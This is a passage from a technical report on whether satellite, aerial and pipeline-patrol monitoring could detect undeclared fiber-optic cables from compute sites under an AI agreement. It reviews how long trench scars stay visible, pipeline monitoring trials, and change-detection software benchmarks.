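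Drains can stay visible for a very long time. Researchers surveying Czech farmland from the air identified drainage systems built between 1890 and 1990, often from dark lines in growing crops only 30 to 40 cm wide. Only 5% of these systems showed up complete and clear, however. Part of the contrast comes from water flowing into the drain, which a sealed fiber conduit would not cause. A trench filled with mixed soil could still produce a crop mark in a dry year, but a 10 cm plow furrow is much less likely to.

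### Grassland and roadside verges

Evidence from grassland is more limited. In mixed prairie, soil and plants along a pipeline built in 1981 still differed from their surroundings ten years later, although many differences had shrunk. In the compaction experiment, sown grass still produced less after four seasons, but the plots varied too much for a firm conclusion.

*A framework for quantifying the extent of impact to plants* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2017) reports on a survey of sparse, dry vegetation along several large pipelines in northwest China. After three years, the plant community had not returned to its original condition. At one site with three pipelines, its makeup differed as far as 50 to 100 m beyond the pipeline area, partly because workers kept driving along a maintenance road. An undeclared cable would need far fewer visits, and regular patrols would make the cable easier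 to notice.

So much fiber runs along roads that roadside verges matter more than open prairie, but the closest evidence for them is a forecast. Vero Fiber Networks proposed a 450-mile line from Reno to Las Vegas, mostly beside highways, with a construction strip 20 feet wide. The Bureau of Land Management expected temporary effects on about 350 acres of desert tortoise habitat. The Desert Tortoise Council (2024), a conservation group, objected that native plants would take decades or longer to grow back and that invasive plants might prevent a full recovery.

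The Council was arguing for stronger protection and had no measurements of the finished line, but its timescale fits Terry and Adler's. In a wet climate, a mown grass verge should recover far sooner, because grass spreads in from the sides and road crews often reseed bare soil. One good growing season could hide a plowed furrow from a satellite. On a gravel shoulder there may be no plants to regrow, and the next grading could erase the scar in a day.

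### Pavement

A slot in asphalt doesn't heal and may become easier to see with age. According to APWA's *Microtrenching and Your Pavement* (2024), cuts can cause crumbling edges, trapped water and potholes. Filling them properly is difficult. In the slots Velasco describes, which are no more than 40 mm wide, the filler has to flow around the cable, support the road and keep water out. In one installation, the cold asphalt on top soon cracked, crumbled and settled. The Iowa DOT (2010) traces similar problems in larger utility trenches to poor filling.

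Follow-up studies have been short and have focused on whether the road and the cable survive. Vaseli (2015), for example, monitored two microtrenching methods in an Edmonton parking lot for two winters. How long a slot stays visible probably depends on when the road is resurfaced. Many roads get a new surface every 10 to 20 years, but a builder could resurface one the week after trenching. Patching can leave a wider stripe than the trench itself. In a repair called a T-cut, workers replace a strip of asphalt wider than the trench to make a stronger joint.

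### From a pipeline corridor to a fiber line

A 50 m pipeline corridor is about 11 times as wide as the 4.6 m strip that IXC expected to disturb. Width affects how quickly the ground recovers as well as how visible it is to a satellite. Roots and seeds from undisturbed plants have to travel only 2.3 m to reach the middle of the strip, compared with 25 m for the pipeline corridor. A plow also turns over much less subsoil than an excavator digging a pipeline trench.

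The satellite measurements carry over poorly. On average, pipeline construction lowered shrub cover by 23% in Terry and Adler's Landsat pixels, which the corridor nearly filled. A 4.6 m strip would cover about 15% of a 30 m pixel, so similar damage would lower the pixel's shrub cover by only

0.15 × 23% ≈ 3.5%.

Normal differences between neighboring patches of desert would easily hide that. An analyst would need sharper images to follow a fiber scar for decades, even where the plants take just as long to return.

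Forest is the exception, because seismic lines and fiber strips have similar widths and the surrounding trees make the gap easy to see. A builder could avoid most of the clearing by following an existing road. The finished strip may also be wider than planned. In a small sample from one desert pipeline, the US Geological Survey (USGS) found that the graded corridor was about 12% wider than the surveyed one.

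Where a crew drills, only the pits and work areas need to recover. The Bureau of Land Management expected no effects on tortoise habitat from nine miles of boring on the Reno–Las Vegas line. Boring that distance would still require about 68 pits at the spacing planned for Los Alamos. In desert or forest, the scar from each work area could last as long as a trench scar of the same width, but as the patches fade, they become harder to recognize as one route. In cropland, tillage could hide them within a year.

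The last column below gives approximate estimates for a plowed line that disturbs a strip 3 to 5 m wide, or for a microtrench in pavement. The estimates assume 30 cm satellite images and an analyst who knows roughly where to look.

| Setting | Disturbance studied | What follow-up found | Estimated time a fiber line stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | Pipeline corridors, about 50 m wide in Ohio | Lower yields after 4–12 years | A few months to 3 years, then occasionally as a crop mark |
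| Grassland | Pipeline corridors | Different plants or soil after 3–10 years | One growing season to 5 years |
| Forest | Seismic lines, about 5–6 m wide | Visible in mature forest after about 35 years, some wet sites still open after 50 | 15 to more than 50 years if the crew cut trees |
| Desert | Pipeline and aqueduct corridors, 25–97 m wide | Half of sites projected to regain shrub cover within 81 years | 10 to more than 80 years |
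| Roadside verge | Planned fiber strip, 6 m wide | No measurements, decades forecast in desert | A few months to 2 years in mown grass, decades in desert |
| Pavement | Microtrenches, up to 4 cm wide in Velasco's description | Some early cracking and settlement | Until resurfacing, often 10–20 years |

### Finding, dating and identifying an old line

A verifier who missed the construction because of clouds, a hold on new images or inattention may still find its scar in one sharp image taken years later, especially in forest or desert. The verifier can then look for the last archived image without the scar.

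The precision of the date will depend on that archive. Suppose an agreement takes effect in January 2027, and the only sharp images of a remote valley come from 2024 and 2029. If the line appears only in the later image, the builder could have laid it before the agreement or two years after. Planet's near-daily images might narrow the date to within a few days, but only if the fresh strip is visible in them.

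A scar's appearance is a poor guide to its age. Trees on an upland line can reach 3 m in 12 years, while a peatland line may still be open after 50, so an age estimate based on tree height could be wrong by decades. Even researchers who study these sites rely on records. Brehm and Culman used aerial photographs from the year of construction to help locate the trenches, and the seismic-line teams took their dates from old images and a survey company's database. Tree rings can give a line's minimum age, but someone has to cut samples on site, and the first trees may have sprouted ten years after the line was cleared.

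An old scar doesn't reveal what is in the ground any better than a new one. Alberta's seismic lines are long, straight and narrow, and most have nothing buried in them. Allred and colleagues found that marks from farm machinery could be mistaken for drains.

A builder could even lay cable along an abandoned seismic line. The bulldozer would knock down the young trees, and an analyst comparing images would see an old clearing reopen, which a new survey or heavy use by off-road vehicles could also cause.

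## Pipeline patrols: trials and services along known routes

Pipeline companies have spent decades watching for unexpected digging, because an excavator can rupture a buried gas line. Excavation, construction and deep plowing cause almost half of all failures in Europe's high-pressure gas pipelines, according to ESA's *Monitoring pipelines from space*. The companies already pay for repeated checks of the same ground for fresh soil and digging machines, which is much of what a verifier would need. Their big advantage over a verifier is that they know where their pipelines are.

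### Helicopter patrols

On a typical patrol, an observer in a helicopter looks for changes along the pipeline. GIM International's *Pipeline Integrity Management from Space* (2016) gives a normal height of 300 feet and a speed of about 200 km/h, which leaves the observer about 18 seconds per kilometer. SGN, which runs gas networks in Scotland and southern England, flies about 2,400 km of pipeline every two weeks. German operators fly monthly. American rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Transmission lines*, require gas companies to look for construction near their lines but allow up to 15 months between patrols in thinly populated areas.

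The German patrols rely heavily on memory. Ochs, Wiertz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effective Risk Detection for Natural Gas Pipelines Using Low-Resolution Satellite Images* that an observer has trouble recalling what a long pipeline looked like a month earlier, and that the pilots' notes lack precise GPS positions. SGN's helicopters solve the location problem by recording GPS-tagged video, and managers review the log after the flight. In a few cases the helicopter lands so that the crew can intervene. But SGN acknowledges that someone could have been digging for up to 13 days before the helicopter came by.

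UKOPA (2025), the association of British pipeline operators, lists three main influences on whether a dig reaches a pipe before anyone notices: how often people dig without permission, how long they take to get down to the pipe, and how often patrols pass. If the work is visible for less time than the gap between patrols, the chance that a patrol passes while there is something to see is

days visible ÷ days between patrols.

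Work visible for three days has a 10% chance of being seen with monthly patrols, 21% with fortnightly ones and 43% with weekly ones, even if the observer never overlooks anything. A monthly patrol would often miss a fiber crew's machines but might still catch the strip of bare soil behind them.

ESA reports that members of the public detect 37% of pipeline problems and aerial surveys only 17%. These are shares of detected problems, so they don't measure recall, but they suggest that helicopter patrols set a fairly low standard for satellites to match. A verifier watching another country would probably miss out on tips from the public, the most productive source, because a farmer who sees a trench being dug is unlikely to know that an AI agreement forbids it.

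### Teaching software to spot digging

Ochs and colleagues wanted software to replace the monthly flights. The team came mainly from the Technical University of Darmstadt, and two members worked for SuperVision Earth, a company that develops pipeline monitoring. They used PlanetScope images with 3 m pixels because sharper images cost more and arrive less often.

The team began with reports from past helicopter flights and listed every kind of change that observers had recorded. Most were construction sites, closely followed by farm activity such as heaps of harvested crops. They then searched for similar changes in Google Earth, at resolutions as fine as 0.5 m, in randomly chosen places in central and southern Europe, mainly Germany. For each change, they noted when it first appeared and obtained two PlanetScope images, one without the change and one with it, usually about a week apart. A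 person marked the changed pixels by hand.

This produced 1,372 pairs. The team randomly assigned 80% to training, 10% to validation, and 10% to a final test set of about 137 pairs. They used the validation set to choose the best version of each model.

Their main model, ChangeFormer, is a neural network with about 41 million adjustable parameters. It compares two images in several steps:

1. The network processes each image separately. Its first stage shrinks an image 256 pixels wide to a grid of 64 by 64 cells and describes each cell with a list of numbers, called a token. These numbers can capture features such as edges and textures. At 3 m per pixel, one cell represents about 12 m of ground.

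2. An attention mechanism lets each cell use information from the others, so that a bright patch beside a row of houses can get a different description from one in the middle of a field.

3. Three more stages repeat this on coarser grids of 32, 16 and 8 cells a side. The fine grids keep small details and the coarse ones capture the general layout.

4. At each of the four scales, a difference module compares the descriptions of the two images. The modules learn during training which differences matter, so that a new building site counts and a change in sunlight doesn't.

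5. A decoder combines the four comparisons, enlarges the result to the original size and classifies each pixel as changed or unchanged.

The attention step uses the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V.

The network calculates a query, a key and a value from each token and collects them in the tables Q, K and V. Multiplying the queries by the keys scores how relevant each cell is to every other cell. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to average the values.

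To train the model, the team needed a measure of how wrong its answers were, called a loss. In pipeline work a missed excavation can cause a disaster, while a false alarm costs somebody a trip, so they also tried a version that penalized misses more heavily:

L = −α y log(ŷ) − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)

Here y is 1 if a pixel changed and 0 if it didn't, and ŷ is the model's predicted probability of change. If the model gives a changed pixel a probability of only 10%, the loss is 2.3 with α = 1 and 18.4 with α = 8. If it gives an unchanged pixel a probability of 90%, the loss is 2.3 in both cases. A high α therefore trains the model to flag uncertain pixels as changed.

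The team scored the results by pixel and by object, where an object is a connected patch of changed pixels. A detected object counted as correct if it overlapped a real change by more than four pixels. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Object recall | Object precision | Object F1 |
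|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeFormer, α = 1 | 81% | 62% | 70% |
| ChangeFormer, α = 2 | 82% | 59% | 68% |
| ChangeFormer, α = 4 | 84% | 55% | 66% |
| ChangeFormer, α = 8 | 88% | 48% | 62% |
| DTCDSCN | 79% | 68% | 73% |
| TinyCD | 80% | 62% | 70% |

For every 100 real changes, the ordinary ChangeFormer found 81 and raised about 50 false alarms. With α = 8, it found seven more changes and raised about 45 more false alarms, a trade an operator might well accept. However, DTCDSCN, an earlier network designed to detect changes to buildings, had the best F1 score, and TinyCD nearly matched ChangeFormer with less than a hundredth of its parameters.

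### What those scores would mean for a cable

Every pair in the test contained a change, and that makes the precision look much better than it would be in service. Suppose for simplicity that each pair had exactly one. The ordinary ChangeFormer would then raise about one false alarm for every two pairs. Now take 1,000 pairs from an ordinary stretch of pipeline where only 20 contain a change. If the software performs as it did in the test, it finds 16 of them and raises about 500 false alarms:

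16 ÷ (16 + 500) ≈ 3% precision.

The real figure could be better or worse, since the team did not test unchanged ground separately, but an operator could still accept 3%. Each image would cover about 770 m, so 1,000 images end to end would cover 770 km of pipeline. At a minute per alarm, one person could check all the alarms in about nine hours.

The recall figure has a different problem, because the test included only changes that someone had already found in Google Earth. Ochs and colleagues also assumed that every change worth reporting is visible at 3 m, because they considered larger changes usually more dangerous. That is a reasonable guess for pipelines, but a fiber plow working through firm grass could leave a mark too faint for 3 m pixels. If the test left out such marks, missing them would not lower the recall figure.

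The scores also don't separate construction from farming, and there is no published score for fiber alone. A model could do very well on building sites and harvest heaps but miss most narrow trenches, with little effect on its overall recall. In one of the paper's examples, the software wrongly flagged a harvested field and missed a small construction site in the same image. The 4.6 m strip that IXC planned would fill only about 38% of the width of a 12 m cell, so ChangeFormer's first step would mix it with the ground on both sides.

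Ochs and colleagues call the software a compelling alternative to helicopters, but they didn't have helicopters search the same ground, so the study can't establish which would find more. SuperVision Earth added drones to its satellite service in September 2022, according to ESA's *SuperVision Pipeline*.

Sharper images have not solved the problem. In *SkyCap* (2025), Weinmann, Schenck and Šiklar tested newer networks for monitoring pipelines, power lines and railways. The three researchers work for LiveEO, a Berlin company that sells this kind of monitoring. They used SkySat optical images with 0.5 m pixels and Capella radar images of the same 19 sites in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Asia. People marked the changes on the optical images, and the team transferred the marks to the radar images.

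On 0.5 m images, the best optical model reached 70% recall and 67% precision, counted by pixel. ChangeFormer reached 62% recall and 66% precision on 3 m images, counted the same way. The two datasets contain different changes, so comparing these scores doesn't show how much smaller pixels help, but detection was still difficult at 0.5 m.

The best radar model had 52% recall and 42% precision. It used only echo brightness, not coherence, which can reveal disturbed soil when brightness doesn't. Some errors may also come from the labels, because the optical and radar images could be taken up to five days apart, and some changes that are obvious in a photograph hardly alter the radar echo.

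Weinmann and colleagues chose places where people were likely to have changed something, so their precision would also be lower on ordinary land. They randomly split image patches between training and testing, so the models may have trained on land right next to the test areas. They describe their findings as indicative rather than conclusive.

### Airborne radar over hidden machines

Trees along a pipeline can hide an excavator from a helicopter observer. The American pipeline regulator, PHMSA, therefore funded the sensor maker Ball Aerospace to find out whether airborne radar could detect machines through foliage, fog or smoke. PHMSA's *Pipeline Damage Prevention Radar* describes a 14-month program, with first flights in Utah to test the equipment and further flights over tree-covered pipelines in California, using aircraft and staff from the utility PG&E.

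*Synthetic aperture radar for pipeline right-of-way monitoring* (Wamsley, Draper and colleagues, 2018) describes tests in towns and countryside in 2016 and 2017. It reports close to 100% detection of vehicles and equipment in the open. Under trees, detection depended on canopy density. An ultra-wideband radar, which sends out a broad range of frequencies, generally penetrated vegetation better. But the leaves often had gaps, and a Ku-band radar, with a wavelength of about 2 cm, gave sharper images of the machines through them.

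Radar alone was often not enough to identify an object. Large machines were frequently recognizable in the Ku-band images, but Wamsley and colleagues found ordinary photographs taken at the same time critical for context and for automated object identification. They also concluded that planning flights for as many unobstructed views as possible raises the overall chance of detection. An aircraft searching for a fiber crew could likewise fly along both sides of a tree-lined road.

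"Close to 100%" is the highest detection rate in any of the pipeline trials, but it applies only to machines present when the aircraft passed. The abstract does not give the number of targets or false alarms. PHMSA planned a final report with a detailed assessment of detection performance, but the report does not appear to be publicly available. For fiber, the result is most relevant to crews like IXC's, whose bulldozers and backhoes would stay at the work site for months. A drilling rig parked under dense trees would be much harder to find.

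### Satellite services in use

Several pipeline operators have replaced helicopters with satellites for routine patrols. LSNed, which manages the pipeline corridor between Rotterdam and Antwerp, announced in April 2026 that it had ended its weekly flights (LSNed, 2026). The corridor contains about 1,400 km of pipelines and 5,000 km of cables. The Dutch company Orbital Eye now analyzes optical and radar images of the area and sends an alert when something changes. LSNed then checks whether it has approved the work.

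LSNed made the decision after a pilot that began in 2025. In the first phase, it compared the satellite results with its helicopter inspections and judged the information equally good. In the second, it tested how quickly alerts arrived. As a customer, LSNed has its own reasons to want reliable monitoring, so its verdict deserves more weight than a vendor's, but it published no count of what each method found or missed.

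Orbital Eye says it monitors more than 400,000 km of infrastructure a year for over 35 customers. One is the American gas company BHE GT&S, which switched the monitoring of about 3,700 miles of pipeline from helicopters to satellites. Fluid Handling's *Orbital Eye wins contract for satellite monitoring of pipeline networks* calls this the first time a US operator has made satellites its primary method. Contracts like these are evidence that the service is useful and affordable. They don't show that it detects more than the old method, because an operator could reasonably choose a cheaper method that misses just as much.

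The most candid account of Orbital Eye's performance is *How can we optimise our assets and practices through innovations*, by Jackson of SGN and van den Berg of Orbital Eye (2023). It describes two British trials in 2023, each with six months of monitoring. The system detected about 100 activities that could threaten the pipe on 140 km of pipeline in northeast England, and about 120 on 150 km of SGN's pipelines in Scotland.

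The system missed a number of relevant events in Scotland. Some were too short or too small, and the detection software needed improvement. In another case, trucks at a roadworks site were visible in the satellite data, but the system didn't report them because they were more than 30 m from the pipeline. SGN counted that as a miss. The total number of missed events was not reported, so recall is unknown.

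SGN later called the trial a success with high potential for wider use, and praised the software for filtering out harmless activity. It also reported that satellite data were unreliable under certain conditions and that image quality limited its engineers' ability to judge threats on demand. Orbital Eye's *Operational Performance Validation Results for a Satellite-Based ROW Monitoring Solution* is far more favorable, and reports that the system can in many cases outperform aerial inspection, with a low false-alarm rate. Both accounts may be accurate, because a weekly satellite report could catch more events than a fortnightly helicopter flight and still miss many small ones.

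Other services use sharper optical images. Stantec, an engineering company, monitors a high-pressure pipeline in densely populated southern Ontario with images that Airbus sharpens to 15 cm. Airbus reports numerous detections, including earthmoving equipment that was dealt with immediately, and one of its images shows both the machine and its tracks. Stantec (2025) reports that many alerts concerned dumped waste or farming, and that the most serious threats were backyard sheds and similar structures built without permission. A service that detects sheds very well may still be poor at detecting narrow trenches.

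Every three months, the software company Satelytics analyzed 50 cm images of the corridors of Southern Company, which owns power utilities in Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi. Southern Company sent people to sites that the software flagged, and Satelytics used the results to improve its models, according to *Seeing the unseen*, a GPS World article by Satelytics' chief executive. Visits to flagged sites can reveal false alarms, but finding what the software missed would also require inspecting places it didn't flag.

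The table covers the best-documented trials and services. Van den Berg is also the source for a trial by the Dutch gas network operator Gasunie.

| Operator and route | Monitoring | Source of the account | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGN, 150 km in Scotland | Weekly reports for six months | Operator and vendor together | Missed some relevant events, no rate |
| Gasunie, nearly 700 km | Six-month trial | Vendor | No rate |
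| LSNed, Rotterdam–Antwerp | Almost continuous | Operator | Judged equal to helicopters, no rate |
| Stantec's client, southern Ontario | 15 cm images | Image supplier and Stantec | No rate |
| Southern Company | 50 cm images every three months | Vendor | Field checks of flagged sites, no rate |

None of these accounts gives recall or precision. The only such figures come from the image sets of Ochs and Weinmann, and company employees helped produce both. An independent test would need a complete list of the digging along a route, compiled without the satellite images, and nobody seems to have published such a list.

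### What a known route makes easier

Knowing the route greatly reduces the amount of land to search. Covering a 500 km pipeline with images 770 m across takes about 650 pairs of images. At one false alarm for every two pairs, an analyst would have about 325 false alarms to check. Searching a corridor 500 km long and 10 km wide would take about 8,500 pairs and produce more than 4,000 false alarms with every new set of images.

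A pipeline operator also knows which work it has approved and can send someone to check the rest. At the Scottish trial's detection rate, a 500 km route would produce about 15 detections a week, which a few people with a permit list and a truck could handle. A verifier abroad would probably have neither the list nor the truck. An AI agreement could supply the list by requiring each party to declare construction near its compute sites in advance, so any unlisted trench would need an explanation.

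The verifier would still have to choose a route to watch. It might suspect a particular road, but it could also monitor a ring around each compute site, which any new cable leaving the site would have to cross. This would work without guessing the builder's path. A ring with a radius of 5 km is about 31 km long, so rings around all 23 data centers in Epoch AI's design would total about 720 km, only slightly more than Gasunie monitored in its trial.

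A new cable would cross the ring at just one point, however, and the crew might spend less than a day there. The Scottish trial missed this kind of short, small event. The disturbed soil would stay visible longer, unless the builder drilled under the ring or used conduit already in the ground.

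## Wide-area tests: software that searches for construction and thin lines

Unlike a pipeline patrol, which starts with a map of the pipe, a verifier searching for an undeclared route may have only a region and a range of dates, so its software has to search the whole region. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the first large research program on such software. The program, SMART, looked for large construction sites. Tests on narrow lines have been smaller, and nobody seems to have published one on fiber.

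### SMART's regions and targets

IARPA's *SMART* names heavy construction as the program's first use case and argues that analysts working by hand can't keep up with the images satellites collect. The research teams used images from Landsat 8, Sentinel-2 and the WorldView satellites, with pixels from 30 m down to 30 cm, and later added images from Planet. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) explains that each system received only an area and a time frame. It had to find its own images in the archives and handle clouds and sensor noise.

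*Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, by Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, describes the main set of test data, which covers more than 4,600 square kilometers in 25 regions around the world from January 2014 to August 2021. The organizers gave the teams 17 regions for training and validation and kept eight for testing. One region near Dubai, of about 400 square kilometers, contains more than 250 sites. A second, less carefully labeled set added over 28,500 sites in 84 regions.

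A site had to be larger than 8,000 square meters, counting all the ground the work changed. Factories, shopping malls, apartment blocks and schools qualified, but standalone roads, parking lots, solar farms and land cleared but not built on did not. The organizers labeled 516 examples of these excluded changes so that the software could learn to ignore them.

A fiber route easily passes the size test. At the 4.6 m width that IXC's machines would have disturbed,

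8,000 m² ÷ 4.6 m ≈ 1,740 m,

so less than two kilometers of the strip covers as much ground as the smallest SMART site. The differences are in shape and duration. A SMART site is a compact block of land where work lasts about two years on average, and the median site has 35 labeled images. A cable crew may finish with one spot in a day and leave a bare strip for a few months. Software that reported the strip would probably have lost points, because a cable trench isn't heavy construction under SMART's rules.

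### How SMART scored the teams, and what they achieved

The main score was F1, the combination of recall and precision that Ochs and colleagues also used. SMART counted whole sites, so a small warehouse weighed as much as an airport. This gave the teams an incentive to draw outlines that were too big, since a sloppy outline could still count as a correct detection. The organizers therefore also measured how much empty land the false alarms covered:

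fractional false positive area = area of false sites ÷ area with no real site.

Separate scores measured how well the software identified the stage of work at each date, and how many days off its estimates were for when each stage began and when the whole project would end.

The first phase ran from January 2021 to April 2022, according to ActuIA's *Focus on SMART, IARPA’s program to identify and monitor large-scale construction*. The second phase added short-lived events. *GeoWATCH Overview*, by the contractor Kitware, gives the Burning Man festival and renaissance fairs as examples. These events are closer in duration to a cable job, but a festival covers far more ground than a trench. The third and last phase focused on moving the technology into other government programs, according to Intelligence Community News' *BlackSky wins IARPA SMART contract*.

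Few results for the phases are public. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) reports that the company had exceeded its detection targets by the end of the second phase, but gives neither the targets nor the scores. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) shows Kitware's F1 score rising over 18 months, including in regions the organizers had withheld. BlackSky, another contractor, published pictures of successful detections but no scores.

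*WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) gives the best public numbers, from a test of Kitware's system on 17 regions using only free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. The average F1 score was 43%, which is what a system would get if it found 43% of the sites and 43% of its reports were correct. Scores ranged from 0 in Peru to 71% in Bahrain, and from 8% to 59% within the United States alone. False sites covered 2.5% of the empty land on average, or about 10 square kilometers in a region the size of the one near Dubai.

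These scores may overstate the system's performance, since the teams also received 17 regions for training and validation, possibly the same ones. On the other hand, the scores are from 2024 and exclude the sharper commercial images, so a system built in late 2026 would probably do better. Still, the result was mediocre, even though the targets were much larger and lasted much longer than a cable trench.

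Some of Kitware's design choices would also hide a trench. Crall and colleagues found it important to merge each satellite's images from a whole year into one by taking the median value of every pixel, which removes clouds and passing changes. If a satellite gets 30 clear images in a year and the strip is bare in ten of them, the median shows grass, so the trench is missing from the image the software searches.

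The system then searches the merged images at 10 m and examines only the promising places at 2 m, so it never looks more closely at anything it missed in the first search. It also discards any patch smaller than 7,200 square meters. It would keep a detected strip one pixel wide only if the strip ran unbroken for at least 720 m. If trees or shadows broke the strip into 500 m pieces, the system would discard them all.

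Kitware's task was to find buildings, but a fiber search could reuse much of the software with different settings and training data. BlackSky's chief technology officer, quoted in Intelligence Community News, said the company's SMART system was originally designed to handle a million square kilometers, so covering a large country may not be the hard part.

### Why several dates work better than two

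A construction site is hard to distinguish from a farm in a comparison of two images. Suppose a wheat field's NDVI falls from 0.7 in June to 0.2 in August, after the harvest. If a bulldozer scrapes a strip of grass beside the road, the strip's NDVI could fall by the same amount.

Images from earlier years separate them. If the field has dropped to about 0.2 every August, there is nothing unusual about this one. The roadside grass normally stays at 0.6 in August, so it stands out:

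departure from normal = this month's value − usual value for the month

Field: 0.2 − 0.2 = 0

Roadside strip: 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

A 4.6 m strip would lower a 10 m pixel only about 0.18 below its normal value, because grass fills the rest of the pixel. That drop is still a clear signal if the normal value varies little from year to year.

Later images also help distinguish a buried cable from other bare ground. A building site stays bare for months, then gains roofs and pavement. A plowed field turns green with the next crop and goes bare again the following year. The strip over a buried cable goes bare once, then slowly greens over. Goldberg and colleagues consider this kind of reasoning largely beyond simple two-image methods, and McVicar and colleagues found that telling types of construction apart requires several views over time.

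If a crew digs a trench across a field just after the harvest, the method can't detect it until the next crop comes up, because the whole field is bare, as it is every August. The method also raises a false alarm when a farmer converts pasture to corn, because that field was never bare in earlier images.

The images also have to be taken close enough together. Greenwell and colleagues spread theirs over six years and found that performance was generally stable between five and 15 dates, which makes sense for projects lasting two years. But 15 dates in six years is about one every five months, so a strip that is bare for two months would often fall between two images.

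Monthly images would suit cable work better. In *WATCH* (unrelated to Kitware's system of the same name), Tadesse, Bartette and colleagues (2026) try to identify the month in which someone disturbed an archaeological site. They use Planet images from 2017 to 2024 with 4.7 m pixels, almost exactly the width of IXC's strip. They say that the visual signs are subtle and that there are few reliable records of past disturbance, both of which are likely to be true of fiber as well.

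### Roads, pipelines and seismic lines in Alberta

The most useful evidence on thin lines comes from the seismic lines of northern Alberta. Nagel, Webster and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Linear Disturbance Mapping via Semantic Segmentation of Sentinel-2 Imagery*, trained a network to label every 10 m pixel as road, pipeline, seismic line or background. The study area covers 443,200 square kilometers. The reference labels came from a provincial map of human disturbance that people had refined by eye, using images with 1.5 m pixels.

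The network found 76% of the road pixels but 48% of those on pipelines and seismic lines. Precision was 79% for roads, 58% for pipelines and 52% for seismic lines. Nagel and colleagues attribute the better score for roads partly to their width and to the bright surface of paved roads. They also point out that pipelines are rare in the data, often run beside roads, and are invisible, so the network can detect only the cleared strip above them. Rarity can't explain the lower scores for seismic lines, though, because the test images contained more than twice as many seismic-line pixels as road pixels.

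The scores may understate the network's ability. The team counted a pixel as part of a line if the line touched any corner of it, which made narrow lines artificially thick. If the network drew such a line at its true width, the extra pixels on both sides would count as missed.

Other features of the test made it easier than a search for new cable. The team split its image tiles at random between training and testing, as Weinmann and colleagues did, and discarded tiles in which lines covered less than 1% of the ground. Alberta has so many lines that roughly 83% of the study area met this threshold, but in a country with fewer lines, false alarms would make up a larger share of the results.

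Nagel and colleagues also mapped lines that already existed, whereas a verifier wants new ones. Comparing one year's map with the next would be a poor way to find them. If the network misses 52% of seismic-line pixels each year and the misses are independent, then

0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 25%

of the pixels on old, unchanged lines would be missing from the first map and present in the second, and would therefore look new. Real misses tend to recur in the same places, so the true share would be lower. It is still much better to have software examine both years' images together.

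### Trenches and craters in Ukraine

Russia's fortifications in Ukraine are the clearest evidence that free satellite images can show long excavations. Ukrinform's *Satellite imagery shows 70km ‘trench’ of Russians in Zaporizhzhia region* reports that the Center for Journalistic Investigations used Sentinel-2 images to find a fortified line running east from near Melitopol. The images indicated that work began in early September 2022. Africk's *Russian field fortifications in Ukraine* maps defenses across the occupied areas and in Russia's Kursk region, where new anti-vehicle ditches were regularly visible in 2024.

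People made these finds by looking at the images, so there are no recall or precision figures for them. The finds are also easier to see than a cable route. An anti-vehicle ditch must be wide enough to stop a tank and, unlike a cable trench, must stay open, and barriers and trenches often run alongside it.

Software tests in Ukraine have concentrated on craters. The University of Maryland's *Researchers use deep learning VHR satellite imagery to map artillery craters* describes a model that searched farm fields in 0.5 m images from 2014. It found 56% of the craters, and 43% of its detections were correct. It was more reliable on larger craters, with an F1 score of 80% for those over 60 square meters. A round crater of that area is about 8.7 m across, or 17 pixels.

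*Application of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Land Plots* (Glazunova, Bolbot and colleagues, 2026) reports 82% to 90% accuracy in detecting craters near Kyiv, using 9,094 images of one 100-square-kilometer area. It mentions another team's model that detects trenches but gives no scores for it.

The table compares these tests. The Alberta scores are based on pixels and the Ukrainian scores on craters, so the trend within each place is more meaningful than the difference between the two places.

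| Target | GSD | Width in pixels | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, Alberta | 10 m | Generally the widest of the three Alberta targets | 76% | 79% | 78% |
| Pipeline strips, Alberta | 10 m | Generally narrower than roads | 48% | 58% | 52% |
| Seismic lines, Alberta | 10 m | Up to 3, often 1 or less | 48% | 52% | 50% |
| Craters over 60 m², Ukraine | 0.5 m | At least 17 if round | | | 80% |
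| All craters, Ukraine | 0.5 m | Varies | 56% | 43% | 48% |
| Fiber strip 4.6 m wide | 10 m | 0.46 | Untested | Untested | |
| Fiber strip 4.6 m wide | 3 m | 1.5 | Untested | Untested | |
| Fiber strip 4.6 m wide | 30 cm | 15 | Untested | Untested | |

Scores fall as targets get smaller relative to the pixel, as the mixing formula predicts. For a fresh fiber strip cut through forest, the seismic-line row is probably the best guide to what Sentinel-2 images could show. A strip in grassland would have less contrast and fade sooner. The crater scores suggest that 30 cm images would make a wide strip much easier to detect, but a 10 cm plow furrow would still be only a third of a pixel wide.

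### Joining broken detections into a route

Software can sometimes trace a line after detecting only half its pixels. It first thins each detected strip to a centerline, which leaves scattered short segments. It then links two segments if the gap between them is small and they point in nearly the same direction.

At the spacing planned for Los Alamos, a bored section would show only pits about 213 m apart, or 21 Sentinel-2 pixels. Software that does not bridge gaps that long would lose the route wherever the crew drilled, but bridging them freely will also join a farm track to a drainage ditch and a hedge.

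A more flexible method uses the network's probability for every pixel, including those too faint to count as detections. It looks for the path with the lowest total cost:

cost of a path = sum of −ln(p) over its pixels,

where p is the estimated probability that a pixel belongs to a line. Suppose two segments lie ten pixels apart and the pixels directly between them each have a probability of 0.2. The straight path costs 10 × 1.61 = 16.1. A curved path of 14 pixels with probabilities of 0.4 costs 14 × 0.92 = 12.8, so the software takes the curve, perhaps because the crew went around a pond.

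In the Alberta test, counting detections along a path would make it easy to tell a real seismic line from a random path, even though nearly half of the network's seismic-line detections were wrong. Based on the published scores, the network correctly labeled about 48% of seismic-line pixels and gave the same label to about 1.9% of all other pixels. Over a kilometer, or 100 pixels, a real line would therefore have about 48 detections and a random path about two.

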